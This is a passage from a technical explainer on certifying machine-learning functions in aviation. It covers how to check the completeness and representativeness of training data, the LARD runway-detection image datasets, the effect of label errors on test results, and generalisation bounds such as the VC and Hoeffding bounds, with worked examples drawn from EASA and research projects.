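Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It reduces the many numbers that make up each example to two, so that the examples can be plotted. The engineer subtracts the average of each column and finds the direction in which the examples spread most widely, then the direction at right angles to it with the widest remaining spread. An example's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the plot. The engineer hopes that a complete data set will fill the plot evenly, so that a hole suggests missing examples and a dense clump suggests redundant ones.

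LNE expected the PCA plot of the ACAS Xu table, which has no gaps, to show an even cloud. Instead, one side of the plot consisted of vertical lines with empty space between them, and the first direction accounted for practically all the spread. LNE tentatively attributed the gaps to the small number of values in each column. It did not check whether the columns needed rescaling, and their difference in scale probably explains the rest. Distances in the table run up to 185,318 feet, with a standard deviation of about 45,000, while the angles are in radians and have a standard deviation below 2. PCA is sensitive to units, so without rescaling the first direction is simply distance, and the lines on the plot are its 39 values.

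To rule out a programming error, the team also ran PCA on 13,910 gas sensor readings of 128 numbers each. Some of the six gases formed neat clusters, so the software was working. Acetone was the most common gas, but its points were widely scattered. A category can therefore look sparse on a PCA plot because it varies a lot, even when it has plenty of examples.

The photographs took more preparation. LNE cut out each marked patch of damage, converted it to grey, and added black borders to make all the patches the same size. The borders made up about three quarters of a typical picture. The team argued that black borders should not add to the spread. But a pixel that is black for a small dent and grey for a large one varies between pictures, so the plot may partly show the size of the damage.

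On the PCA plot, the dents covered their area fairly evenly, while the lightning strikes formed one tight clump and one sparse cloud. Either lightning strikes vary greatly and the data barely cover them, or they vary little and these examples are not typical. PCA could not show which explanation was correct, and it is hard to see how any other method could with only 37 lightning photographs in total.

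The team then added 20 altered copies of every lightning photograph and 5 of every dent. The sparse cloud filled in, which EASA's report takes as a sign of better completeness. That interpretation is too favorable, because altered copies of one strike fill the plot around that strike but don't add kinds of damage missing from the original photographs. The arrangement of the dents also changed, which the team read as a possible loss of representativeness. Some of that change may come from PCA itself, because adding data shifts the directions onto which it projects the original data.

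The result for entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in an image are, is even more doubtful. The photographs averaged about 7 bits, with a maximum close to 8. The team concluded that the images were simple by comparing these values with theoretical limits of 19.6 and 23.9 bits, which it had calculated from the number of pixels. But a pixel's brightness normally has only 256 possible values, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 256 = 8 bits, however large the image. If the team measured brightness, as the maximum near 8 suggests, the photographs' average entropy was close to the highest possible.

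Other tools use a trained model to examine the data. Cleanlab, a commercial tool with a free version, picks out oddities, near-duplicates and doubtful labels from how a model represents and classifies each example. It listed 3,445 problems in a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. LNE then replaced its model, which was 97% accurate, with one that was 75% accurate. The new list of oddities was full of clear digits, and the list of near-duplicates paired some 1s with 0s. The tool's results therefore depend on the model as well as the data, so a developer can't rely on them until late in the project, when changing the data is expensive.

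### When the proportions are wrong

A data set can fill every cell and still be unrepresentative. Suppose the developers of the landing camera expect from weather records that, of every 1,000 approaches, 700 will be in clear air, 200 in haze and 100 in rain. Their test set of 1,000 independent images contains 760 in clear air, 190 in haze and 50 in rain.

| Weather | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)² / expected | Error rate | Weight |
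|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 760 | 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Haze | 200 | 190 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.05 |
| Rain | 100 | 50 | 25.0 | 4% | 2.00 |

No bin is empty, so a completeness check would pass. The chi-square test adds up the fourth column, which gives about 30.6. The three counts must total 1,000, so only two can vary freely, which gives the test two degrees of freedom. A sum above 5.99 would then occur by chance only one time in twenty. A sum of 30.6 or more would occur about once in 4.5 million times, so the test set does not have the expected mix.

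How much this matters depends on where the detector makes its errors. If its true error rates are those in the table, its average over the test set is

0.76 × 0.1% + 0.19 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.37%.

With the expected mix of weather, the average is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 4% = 0.57%.

The detector would make about 50% more errors on the aircraft than the test suggested, although it behaved identically in both cases. If its error rate had been the same in all weather conditions, the wrong mix of conditions would have made no difference.

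Reweighting corrects for this without any new images. The developer divides each condition's expected share by its share in the test set to get a weight, then multiplies each image's result by the weight for its condition. Each rainy image then counts double and each clear one slightly less than once, and the weighted average is 0.57%.

The correction makes the result depend on very few errors. At an error rate of 4%, fifty rainy images produce two errors on average, and those two errors account for 70% of the corrected figure. There is also a 13% chance that the fifty images produce no errors. Doubling that count would still give zero, and the developer would greatly overstate the detector's performance. If the test set contains no rainy images, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. Reweighting can correct proportions, but it depends both on the completeness of the data and on someone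 knowing the proportions expected in service.

### Comparing whole images

Weather is a single column with three possible values. Checking one column at a time can miss large differences between data sets, because two sets may match on how often the runway is wet and how often the sun is low but differ on how often both occur together. Statisticians have developed two-sample tests that compare data sets across many dimensions at once.

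One of these tests uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is calculated from a similarity score that is close to 1 for two nearly identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. The engineer adds the average similarity within set A to the average similarity within set B, then subtracts twice the average similarity between A and B. If both sets come from the same distribution, examples from A resemble those in B about as much as they resemble each other, and the result is near zero. To judge whether it is close enough to zero, the engineer shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random, and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times, then checks whether the original result is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

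Another test trains a classifier to predict which set an example came from. If the sets are the same size and the classifier is right no more than half the time on new examples, it has found no difference between the sets. If it does better, engineers can examine the images that distinguished the sets, which may lead them to the cause.

For certification, these tests have several weaknesses:

- They need a sample from real operations, which does not exist before the function enters service. Developers can compare the training set with the test set, but both may lack the same rainy approaches, and two halves of a flawed collection will agree with each other perfectly.
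- Similarity between raw images means little, because shifting a runway by a few pixels changes most of the numbers. Developers usually convert each image into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, with a separate trained network. The test can then detect only the differences that the embedding preserves.
- The verdict depends on the amount of data. If the weather example had 100 images in the same proportions (76, 19 and 5), the chi-square sum would be 3.1 and the set would pass. With 100,000 images, a harmless mix of 70.5%, 19.9% and 9.6% would fail, with a sum of about 20. The same holds for tests in many dimensions.
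- The examples have to be independent. Counting neighbouring video frames as separate examples makes chance differences look significant.

A failed test should therefore prompt an investigation, while a pass is weak evidence unless the developer can state how large a difference the test would have detected.

### Similar recordings, unstable scores

LNE tried a comparison of this kind on speech, using a score called the degree of correspondence. The score compares each example with its nearest neighbours in both sets, and two identical sets should get 1.0. LNE copied three short recordings, converted the originals and the copies into embeddings, and compared them. Three runs gave scores of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66. LNE then found that the network producing the embeddings gave different numbers for the same recording each time.

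The team switched to three better-known speech networks and tried a harder test, in which the two sets contained the same commands in different words ("Fetch my shoes" and "Go get me my shoes"). Over ten runs, the average score was 86% with Wav2Vec2, 66% with HuBERT and 52% with SpeechT5. Individual runs with Wav2Vec2 ranged from 76% to 91%. Comparing three recordings with three others took ten minutes on a laptop. LNE also tried simpler measures of distance on every layer of all three networks, but they didn't consistently match commands with the same meaning on any layer.

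LNE did not develop the method further and never applied it to the air traffic recordings. EASA acknowledges in its report that the trial does not rule out similarity measures in general. The trial tested for sameness of meaning, whereas the transcriber's problems are noise and accents. A more relevant question, still open, is whether the embeddings would have separated French from Chinese accents. Anyone who plans to compare runway images through an embedding would benefit from repeating the trial's first check, comparing a data set with an exact copy of itself, before trusting any other score.

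### Asking an expert

The last method LNE applied was a checklist from BSA, a software industry association. BSA wrote it to prevent bias against groups of people, so it includes checks that the training data have the same demographic make-up as the population that will use the system, and that each subgroup is large enough. LNE applied the checklist to aircraft encounters by treating them as a population.

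Women supplied 25% of the samples in the air traffic recordings but make up only 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the data failed the representativeness check. Splitting the recordings by role showed that the whole mismatch came from the controllers. Women supplied 5.6% of the pilot samples, against about 5% in reality, and half of the controller samples, against a reference figure of 20%. The mismatch is fairly harmless, since the data contain thousands of recordings of controllers of both sexes and reweighting could restore the proportions.

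For ACAS Xu, LNE divided the time until loss of vertical separation into four bands, from "extreme risk" to "safe", which held 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the rows. It judged the two middle bands under-represented. When it divided the rows by distance, 95% were in the "safe" band above 2,000 feet and none were between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. The team blamed the uneven distribution on its choice of bands, which it had made without experts in the field.

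A simpler explanation for these percentages is how the designers spaced their grid. The time column has ten values, each with the same number of rows, so 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% mean that four, one, one and four of those values fall in the respective bands. Likewise, 95% is 37 of the 39 distances. The percentages would be the same however often real drones came close to colliding. The table is complete, but to judge whether it is representative, LNE would have needed records or simulations of real encounters.

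### Symptoms without causes

*MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, including the difficulty of the task, the size of the model, the number of dimensions, and how the data were sampled, labelled and processed. Ideally, a method would isolate the effect of each factor, but none of the methods the consortium tested could do this for even a few factors, and all required careful expert analysis.

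In practice, the checks can reveal a problem in the data without identifying its cause. A sparse region on a plot of runway images might come from too few flights, from a labelling rule that excluded half-hidden runways, or from an engineer who deleted dark frames as faulty. The plot looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. LNE's own results are a good argument for expert judgement, because its mistakes with PCA, entropy and the distance bands all came from correct calculations on data that somebody had misunderstood.

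EASA's report calls the field immature and advises developers never to rely on a single method. It recommends that they use the ODD to set requirements before collecting data, then use the trained model's errors to find what they missed. As a first step, it proposes that applicants document the factors they considered and the methods they chose, with reasons, so that experts can review the reasoning. This is a modest outcome for a project meant to identify concrete means of compliance. For DM-07, the project gives applicants a set of tools and some well-documented failures, but no test that an authority could accept on its own.

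(The other two parts of the project, on generalisation bounds and on robustness, ended with firmer results for small networks than for large ones.)

### Deriving the domain from the data

All the completeness checks so far require someone to define the ODD first. Experts can usually give a range for each parameter, but they struggle with combinations, such as which speeds are possible at which altitudes in which weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recorded operations instead.

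Their method, from the German Aerospace Center, puts a small bell-shaped hill on every recorded state. The hill has height 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. To score a new state x, the program combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the hills at that point:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Two hills with heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at x give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using recorded states held back for this, so that no more than a chosen share, say 10%, of future states of the same kind will fall outside the domain. If some states are known to be unacceptable, the program narrows the nearest hills until those states' scores are low enough.

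Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. Because the true domain was known, they could check the results on a million test states for each part. Over 99% of the states that the method admitted belonged to the domain. But at the 10% threshold it admitted only 59% of the valid test states in the vertical part and 46% in the horizontal part, because the recordings contained no states from large areas of the true domain.

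The method handles forbidden combinations well. In one experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical domain and tested whether the derived domain wrongly included it. A simpler method that wraps the tightest convex surface around all the data included 55% of the test points from that region. The hills included 4%, which fell to 0.6% once the program had examples of what to exclude.

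A derived ODD is circular evidence of completeness, though, if the developer uses it to check the same data set it came from. Any situation missing from the data is also missing from the ODD, so the data will pass. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their derived domain shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe, so it can include a dangerous state that was recorded or leave out a valid one that wasn't. They offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge. It is most useful when the developer derives the ODD from separate data, such as years of ordinary airline flights, and then checks the training images against it.

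### The parameter that nobody listed

The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues pointed to a more basic circularity when it warned about incomplete lists of parameters. Counts, pairs and patterns all start from a list of parameters. So does the derived domain, because it is built in a space whose axes somebody has already chosen. It can show that two listed parameters never take certain values together, but it cannot add a missing parameter. If snow banks are not on the list, a data set without a single snow bank can score 100%.

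This objection applies fully to ACAS Xu. The six numbers describe one other aircraft, so examining the 94 million rows would not reveal that there might be a second.

Images are a partial exception, because a camera also records things that nobody specified. If the data include a few snow banks, they may appear as a cluster on a plot, or as a group of images on which the detector keeps failing, and an engineer who looks at those images can add snow to the list. A two-sample test against images from early service flights might also detect a difference before anyone has identified it. These possibilities are the best reasons to persist with label-free methods despite LNE's mixed results. They all depend on a camera having recorded snow at least once, and on a person recognising what the unusual images have in common.

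If the developers flew only between May and September, analyzing their images will not add snow banks to the list. The list also has to draw on accident and incident reports, airport maintenance records, and pilots who have landed in northern Norway in February.

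## Building an image data set for visual landing

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public set of runway images seen from the front of an approaching aircraft. Engineers from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and other French institutions made it because companies working on visual landing kept their images private. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses LARD to try out the data requirements of the upcoming standard ED-324/ARP6983. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger version.

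LARD serves the first stage of a three-stage system, in which a detector draws a box around the runway. The second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and the third uses ordinary geometry to compute the aircraft's position from the corners.

### Turning an approach into numbers

Six numbers determine the view of a given runway from a camera fixed to the aircraft's nose. Three give the aircraft's position, and the other three give its attitude: yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilted).

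| Parameter | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | up to 4° either side | up to 3° either side |
| Yaw | up to 10° | up to 24°, falling to 18.5° near the runway |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | up to 10° | up to 30°, falling to 10° near the runway |

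The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the threshold, the painted line where the runway begins. By the 2023 definitions, an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point has already crossed the threshold, and the near corners of the runway are out of the picture, yet the same paper requires the whole runway to be visible. The 2026 version removes this contradiction by stopping 280 metres before the threshold.

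The ODD also requires clear daylight and a runway with a "piano", the row of white stripes just past the threshold. Google Earth Studio, the program Cappi and colleagues used to make the images, could not render bad weather or a realistic night. They therefore removed both from the ODD and reported the change to the designers of the whole system, as the draft standard allows. The landing aid is therefore meant for conditions in which the pilot can already see the runway, but Ducoffe and colleagues point out that most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather.

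Engineers have to restate some of the ODD in terms of the image. Haze becomes a range of contrast, for example, and the approach angles become a region where the runway can appear. Cappi and colleagues sort the other visible things by how much they should matter. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the detector must work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. A fourth list covers things that rule a runway out, such as cars and a central divider, because from several kilometres away a motorway can have the right shape while its markings are too small to see. Somebody still has to think of the snow bank to list it, but engineers can use the lists to decide what to look for when the detector fails.

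### Rendering the runways

A virtual globe such as Google Earth lays satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. The developer sets a camera position, direction and field of view, and the globe renders the image. For the 2023 training set, Ducoffe and colleagues made 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set had 2,221 rendered images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, plus 103 real frames of 38 runways, which the team took with permission from YouTube landing videos and labelled by hand. The released data have since grown. The 2024 record, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2024), lists over 17,000 rendered images and more than 1,800 real ones.

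LARD 2.0 covers many more runways, about 980 in total. Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 with poor satellite imagery. They drew 30 camera poses per runway and rendered each pose with five generators: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The simulators can produce clouds and darkness, but the team used only clear daylight so that all five sources would be comparable.

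The poses are sampled uniformly within each range, whereas the 2023 version used bell curves centred on the middle. Uniform sampling covers the edges of the ODD better, but it makes the data set less representative because pilots mostly fly near the middle.

In principle the scheme yields 30 × 980 × 5 = 147,000 images. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, reports 115,259 after cleaning, and the later paper gives about 110,000. Bing Maps lost the most images, with 18,125 left of roughly 29,400. The team discarded poses that fell inside a hillside and runways with badly degraded markings or rippling surfaces. These deletions were sensible but uneven. Airports in mountains probably lost more images than airports on plains, and a rule against degraded markings can also remove runways whose paint really is worn. A developer who wants credit for completeness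 has to recount the cells of the ODD after cleaning.

### Labelling a corner without looking at it

Nobody has to mark the corners on a rendered image, because the developer knows where the camera is and can calculate where each corner appears. The first step uses the camera's position and attitude to express the corner's location relative to the camera: X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead. The second step projects it onto the image:

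u = u₀ + f·X/Z and v = v₀ + f·Y/Z

Here u₀ and v₀ are the pixel coordinates of the image centre, and f is the focal length in pixels. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60°, so f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from 6,000 metres, appears 887 × 45 / 6,000 ≈ 6.7 pixels wide.

The calculation is exact, so any error comes from the coordinates. Cappi and colleagues wrote that automatic projection "directly satisfies the requirement for label accuracy", but this holds only if the runway's recorded corners are right. Bougacha and colleagues found that the corners in an open database of the world's runways were typically wrong by a few metres. The generators also placed the same runway in different positions. A sideways error of five metres is less than one pixel from 6,000 metres away, but 16 pixels from 280 metres.

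To correct this, the team built a separate table of corners for each generator. They placed a virtual camera above every threshold, looking straight down, and threw out views in which the markings were missing or unclear. They labelled the piano by hand in 500 of the pictures, trained a network to find it in the rest, and converted the piano's lower corners back into latitude and longitude. Pagetti and colleagues also used about 3,400 hand-sorted pictures to train another network to separate usable overhead views from unusable ones. After that, labelling all the images from one generator takes a few minutes. People now check the networks that label the images instead of labelling the images themselves, and an applicant would have to show that those networks are accurate enough.

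### What the detectors scored

Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors from the widely used YOLO family and tested them on rendered images of airports absent from the training set. They counted a predicted box as correct if the area it shared with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, was large enough. Their main measure, average precision, summarises the proportion of the detector's boxes that are correct as its confidence threshold falls and it finds more of the runways, with 1 being a perfect score.

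A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 when the required overlap was 50% and 0.812 when it was 75%. A score of 0.967 does not mean that the detector missed 3.3% of runways. For the safety assessment, an applicant would need the probabilities of missing a runway and of detecting one that isn't there, at the confidence threshold used in flight.

A required overlap of 50% is also lenient for distant runways. For a runway 6.7 pixels wide, a predicted box of the right size but two pixels too far left still overlaps the true box by about 54%. That may be accurate enough for a detector that only crops the image, but not for locating the runway's corners. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds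 of metres, mostly along the track. If the system judged distance by runway width alone, measuring 7.7 pixels instead of 6.7 would make the runway seem almost 800 metres too close. Their own corner-finding network, trained on LARD 2.0 and tested on cropped images, had a median error of 1.9 pixels but a mean of 4.4, because a minority of difficult images produced very large errors.

Many images contain a second runway for which the aircraft is slightly outside the approach permitted by the ODD. Detecting this runway is scored as a false alarm, even though the runway is there. Bougacha and colleagues labelled 8,178 such runways in the test set as "Extended ODD". The detector trained without them found 57% of them, and one trained with them found 95%. The team then devised a score that counts whichever of these runways give the detector the best result. This is reasonable for comparing detectors,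 but an authority should not use it to decide whether a detector passes, because which runways count depends on the detector's own output.

### From rendered runways to real ones

All of these scores are for rendered images. The 2023 paper sets out a test on real frames but reports no detection results, and LARD 2.0 reports none on real frames either. Pagetti and colleagues ran a detector on a video of an airliner landing in good weather at Lanzarote, an airport outside the data set, but gave no score. One such landing can show that a detector trained on rendered images works on real footage, but not how often it fails.

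The nearest measurement comes from Bougacha and colleagues, who compared image generators by training eleven detectors: five on one generator each, five on all but one, and one on all of them. The detector trained on all of them performed best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, apparently because it had learned that simulator's textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both lay flat satellite photographs over the ground, did reasonably well on each other's images. Leaving one generator out of training usually reduced performance only slightly.

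The detector trained on all the sources was also trained on several times as many images as the single-source detectors, so variety does not explain all of its advantage. Variety probably explains some of it, because the Google Earth detector transferred better than the X-Plane detector even though the set has fewer Google Earth images.

The small loss from leaving out one generator does not justify expecting a similarly small loss on images from a real camera, because the five generators have too much in common. None of their images in LARD 2.0 contains cloud, a reflection in the windscreen, an insect on the lens or blur from vibration, so leaving one generator out does not test the detector against any of these.

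A direct measurement has to separate the effect of the real camera from the effect of an unfamiliar airport. Ducoffe and colleagues planned for this by including real frames of five runways that also appear in the training set. For example, if a detector misses 1% of rendered images of familiar runways, 3% of rendered images of new runways and 4% of real frames of familiar runways, then unfamiliar airports add two percentage points to the miss rate and the real camera adds three.

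Pairing each real frame with a rendered one gives a more precise comparison. The developer renders the same runway from the same pose at the same time of day, then compares the detector's errors on the two images. This requires knowing the camera's pose, which YouTube videos do not include. The videos are also mostly filmed from the cockpit rather than the nose, which shifts the runway towards the lower right of the image, so part of any difference in errors would come from the camera's position.

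### When rendered images can earn credit

EASA treats synthetic data differently in training and testing. Under DM-01, applicants may add synthetic data to the training set where the collected data are incomplete. Under DM-07, EASA anticipates that the test set will "ideally" be real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate an accurate simulation, because the simulation is their reference. A visual landing network doesn't qualify, because its reference is the view from an actual aircraft.

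It makes sense to treat training and test images differently. Unrealistic training images will produce a poor detector, but a good test will reveal the problem. If the test images are unrealistic in the same way, the problem will not be found until the aircraft is in service.

An applicant can therefore train on rendered images with little justification but needs to justify each one in the test set. Cappi and colleagues list the suitability of the source as a data quality requirement and leave the justification of synthetic images to future work. One plausible justification would start from paired images. If the corner errors on real frames and their rendered counterparts agree within, say, half a pixel in every band of distance and sun height, the developer has some reason to trust rendered images for conditions between those in the pairs, although agreement in sunshine is not evidence that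 rendered snow is accurate.

Rendered images are most valuable for conditions that pilots avoid, such as a steep approach with 30° of roll, but those conditions also have the fewest real frames to check the images against. Developers still have to collect real data, but they can choose flights that test the generator at the limits of safe flight and use the generator for the rest. Rendering is also better than any flight campaign at changing only the sun's height.

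### Keeping the test airports apart

Splitting LARD 2.0 randomly into training and test images would ruin the test, because the data set contains up to five versions of the same pose. If each image had an even chance of going into either set, a test image with four other versions would have at least one of them in the training set with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%. Video frames have the same problem. If a random fifth of them go into the test set, 96% of those test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

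Dividing by flight removes these near-duplicates but can still put one landing at Toulouse in the training set and another in the test set, so the network can recognise the hangars and the road beside the runway. Testing on new flights to the same airports is right for a system approved only at listed airports. If the system is meant to work at any suitable airport, the developer has to divide the data by airport, as Bougacha and colleagues do, with about half the airports in each set. EASA may accept some data in common between the two sets in less critical applications.

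The corner-finding network of Valentin and colleagues had a mean error of 1.6 pixels on the training images and 4.4 on the test images. Dividing the images randomly between the two sets would probably have produced a test error closer to 1.6 pixels.

Dividing by airport does not make the two halves of LARD 2.0 fully independent, because both come from the same generators and the same piano-finding network supplied their corners. Pretraining can also introduce dependence. Valentin and colleagues started from a network pretrained by others on 142 million images, which cut the median test error from 3.2 pixels to 1.9. Those images may well include photographs of the test airports. The gain probably comes from better general vision, but an applicant who has to state the origin of all training data would need to check. Independence also affects the amount of evidence, since thirty pictures of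 one runway give less information about the error rate than one picture each of thirty runways.

### Wrong labels limit what a test can show

Suppose the detector only has to answer whether a picture contains a runway. Its true error rate e is 0.1%, and people labelled the test pictures with an error rate q of 1%. The test records an error whenever detector and label disagree, which for a yes/no answer happens when exactly one of them is wrong. If the two make mistakes independently, the measured error rate is

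e(1 − q) + q(1 − e) = 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.1%.

If 1% of the labels are wrong and the detector errs on 0.1% of pictures, a test of 10,000 pictures would record about 110 errors, of which the detector caused 10. A flawless detector would still be charged with about 100 errors because of the wrong labels. Both counts vary by around 10 by chance, so the test cannot distinguish the two detectors. Such labels would be useless for testing against a target like the 10⁻⁴ per approach that Durand and colleagues propose.

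Correcting the measured error rate for label errors requires a precise estimate of the label error rate. The corrected rate is e = (m − q) / (1 − 2q), where m is the measured error rate and q is the label error rate. With q = 1%, the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But if the developer believes that q is 0.9%, the result doubles to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it falls to zero. Estimating q to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require carefully checking about 38,000 labels, nearly four times the size of the test set.

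Correcting the labels takes less time. At two minutes a picture, a reviewer can check the 110 disagreements between detector and label in under four hours, compared with about 330 hours for the whole set. However, this review can only lower the detector's error count, because it skips pictures on which the detector and the label agree but are both wrong, and these count as successes. If the mistakes were independent, there would be one such picture in 100,000, but haze makes both people and networks more likely to make mistakes. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which answer came from the detector.

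Having a second person label every picture takes another 330 hours, plus about seven hours to settle the roughly 200 disagreements. If each person errs independently on 1% of pictures, both will be wrong on about one in 10,000. The real figure is again higher, because pictures that are hard for one person tend to be hard for the other.

At an airport with parallel runways, a network can locate one runway perfectly and still get a large error because the label, though accurate, gives the corners of the other. Valentin and colleagues found that such airports account for 64.3% of LARD 2.0. They solved the problem by painting a small coloured square in the corner of each picture to indicate which runway the pilot wanted. On an aircraft, some other equipment would have to supply that choice, so the solution adds a requirement to the system.

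The worst label errors make a detector's measured error lower than its true error. Suppose the piano-finding network always places corners a metre outside the paint. A detector trained on those labels learns the same offset, and because the test labels share it, the detector scores very well even though the aircraft's computed position is slightly wrong on every approach. More labels from the same network would not help. Official survey coordinates would not help either, at least for rendered images, because the generators put runways metres away from their true positions. Someone has to compare a sample of labels for each generator's images with the visible paint.

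For real frames, a test aircraft that records its own position and attitude could use survey coordinates to label its video automatically. Its instruments would have to be accurate. At LARD 2.0's resolution, a pitch error of 0.1° shifts every labelled runway corner by 1.5 pixels, and at 70 metres per second, a clock error of a tenth of a second misplaces the aircraft by seven metres. The alternative is for a person to mark the runway's edges by hand, which is difficult when the runway may be less than seven pixels wide.

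## How much test data an error-rate claim needs

Even when the labels are right and the test airports are new, a test set is a sample, so its error rate will differ by chance from the rate in flight. The likely size of that difference depends on the number of independent examples. EASA brought the mathematics of this problem into its guidance through two studies with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autopilot software. The first, published in 2020, examined a camera-based landing aid. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which ran until May 2021 and examined a camera-based system for detecting other aircraft.

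Daedalean's landing aid guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. EASA reports that the project combined "complexity-based" and "evaluation-based" bounds as evidence for objective LM-04, the bound on the generalisation gap. Complexity-based bounds use the training data and the size of the model family, while evaluation-based bounds use a separate test set and need far less data.

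### A bound for every model in the family

Complexity-based bounds go back to work that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971. With slightly simpler symbols, the version that EASA prints is

G < √[ (d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N ]

- G is the generalisation gap, here measured from the error on the training data.
- N is the number of training examples.
- d is the VC dimension of the model family, which measures how many different patterns the family can fit.
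- δ is the probability that the bound fails. If δ is 0.01, the bound holds for at least 99% of the training sets that developers might have drawn. (In EASA's stability formula, δ was the size of a change in the input.)
- log is the natural logarithm.

The VC dimension of a family of models is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a sheet of paper, it is three. Three dots in a triangle can be colored black or white in eight combinations, and for each one some line separates the black dots from the white. No arrangement of four dots allows this. For neural networks, the VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as the number of weights. A family with a high VC dimension could fit nonsense labels as easily as true ones, so a low training error is weak evidence that the model has learned anything general.

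Suppose the VC dimension is one million, the permitted gap is 0.01 and δ is 0.01. Squaring both sides gives

0.0001 = (1,000,000 × log(2N/1,000,000) + 4.6) / N,

and trial and error leads to an N of about 124 billion. The confidence term, 4.6, is negligible beside the 12.4 million that comes from the size of the family.

| Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 83 percentage points |
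| 100 million | 23 percentage points |
| 10 billion | 3 percentage points |
| 124 billion | 1 percentage point |

The logarithm turns negative below half a million examples, and the formula no longer applies. Durand and colleagues trained their runway detector on 23,442 real images and 5,000 rendered ones. Its core is ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million weights, so this bound provides no guarantee for their detector.

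The formula is correct but extremely pessimistic, because it has to hold for the worst model in the family and for any distribution of images. In practice, networks with more weights than training examples often do well on new data. In the lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, Gerchinovitz asks whether this is a statistical paradox.

### Tighter bounds for trained networks

One way to a tighter bound is to compress the network. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of course notes, gives a simpler formula for a family with a finite number of models, |H|:

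gap ≤ √[ (log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2N ]

If developers prune and round the weights until the whole network fits into one million bits (125 kilobytes), there are at most 2^1,000,000 such networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,000. A gap of 0.01 then requires 3.5 billion training examples, which is 36 times fewer than before but still far more than anyone has. The bound covers only the compressed network, so the aircraft must run that version.

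The MLEAP research project also tried generalisation bounds, which were informative for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. This is unsurprising given the first formula, which limits the gap to three percentage points for a VC dimension of 10,000 and 100 million examples.

EASA's report on the project also warns that some norm-based measures, which are based on the size of a network's weights, correlate negatively with generalisation. An applicant who used one to choose between two detectors would tend to pick the worse one. These measures can mislead because weight size is partly arbitrary. In a network whose activation function only replaces negative numbers with zero, a developer can multiply one layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. The outputs stay the same, but the sum of the squared weights may change greatly.

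*Bound to Disagree* (2026) compares recent bounds for deep networks by whether they can be computed, whether they are tight enough to exclude anything, and whether they apply only to certain kinds of network. Some contain constants that nobody can calculate, and another works only for networks with particular kinds of connections.

The paper's own method uses a surrogate, a second model for which a good bound exists. If the surrogate errs on at most 3% of images and disagrees with the deep network on at most 1%, the deep network errs on at most 4%. Counting disagreements requires no labels, which would help an operator that has thousands of recorded landing approaches but nobody to label the runway corners. The disagreement rate is still estimated from a sample, so the operator needs enough independent approaches.

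### Testing one frozen model

An evaluation-based bound avoids the problem of the model family. Once developers have frozen the weights, and provided the test images played no part in choosing them, there is only one model to consider. |H| is then 1, its logarithm is zero, and what remains is Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate the error rate to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, a tester needs

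N = log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

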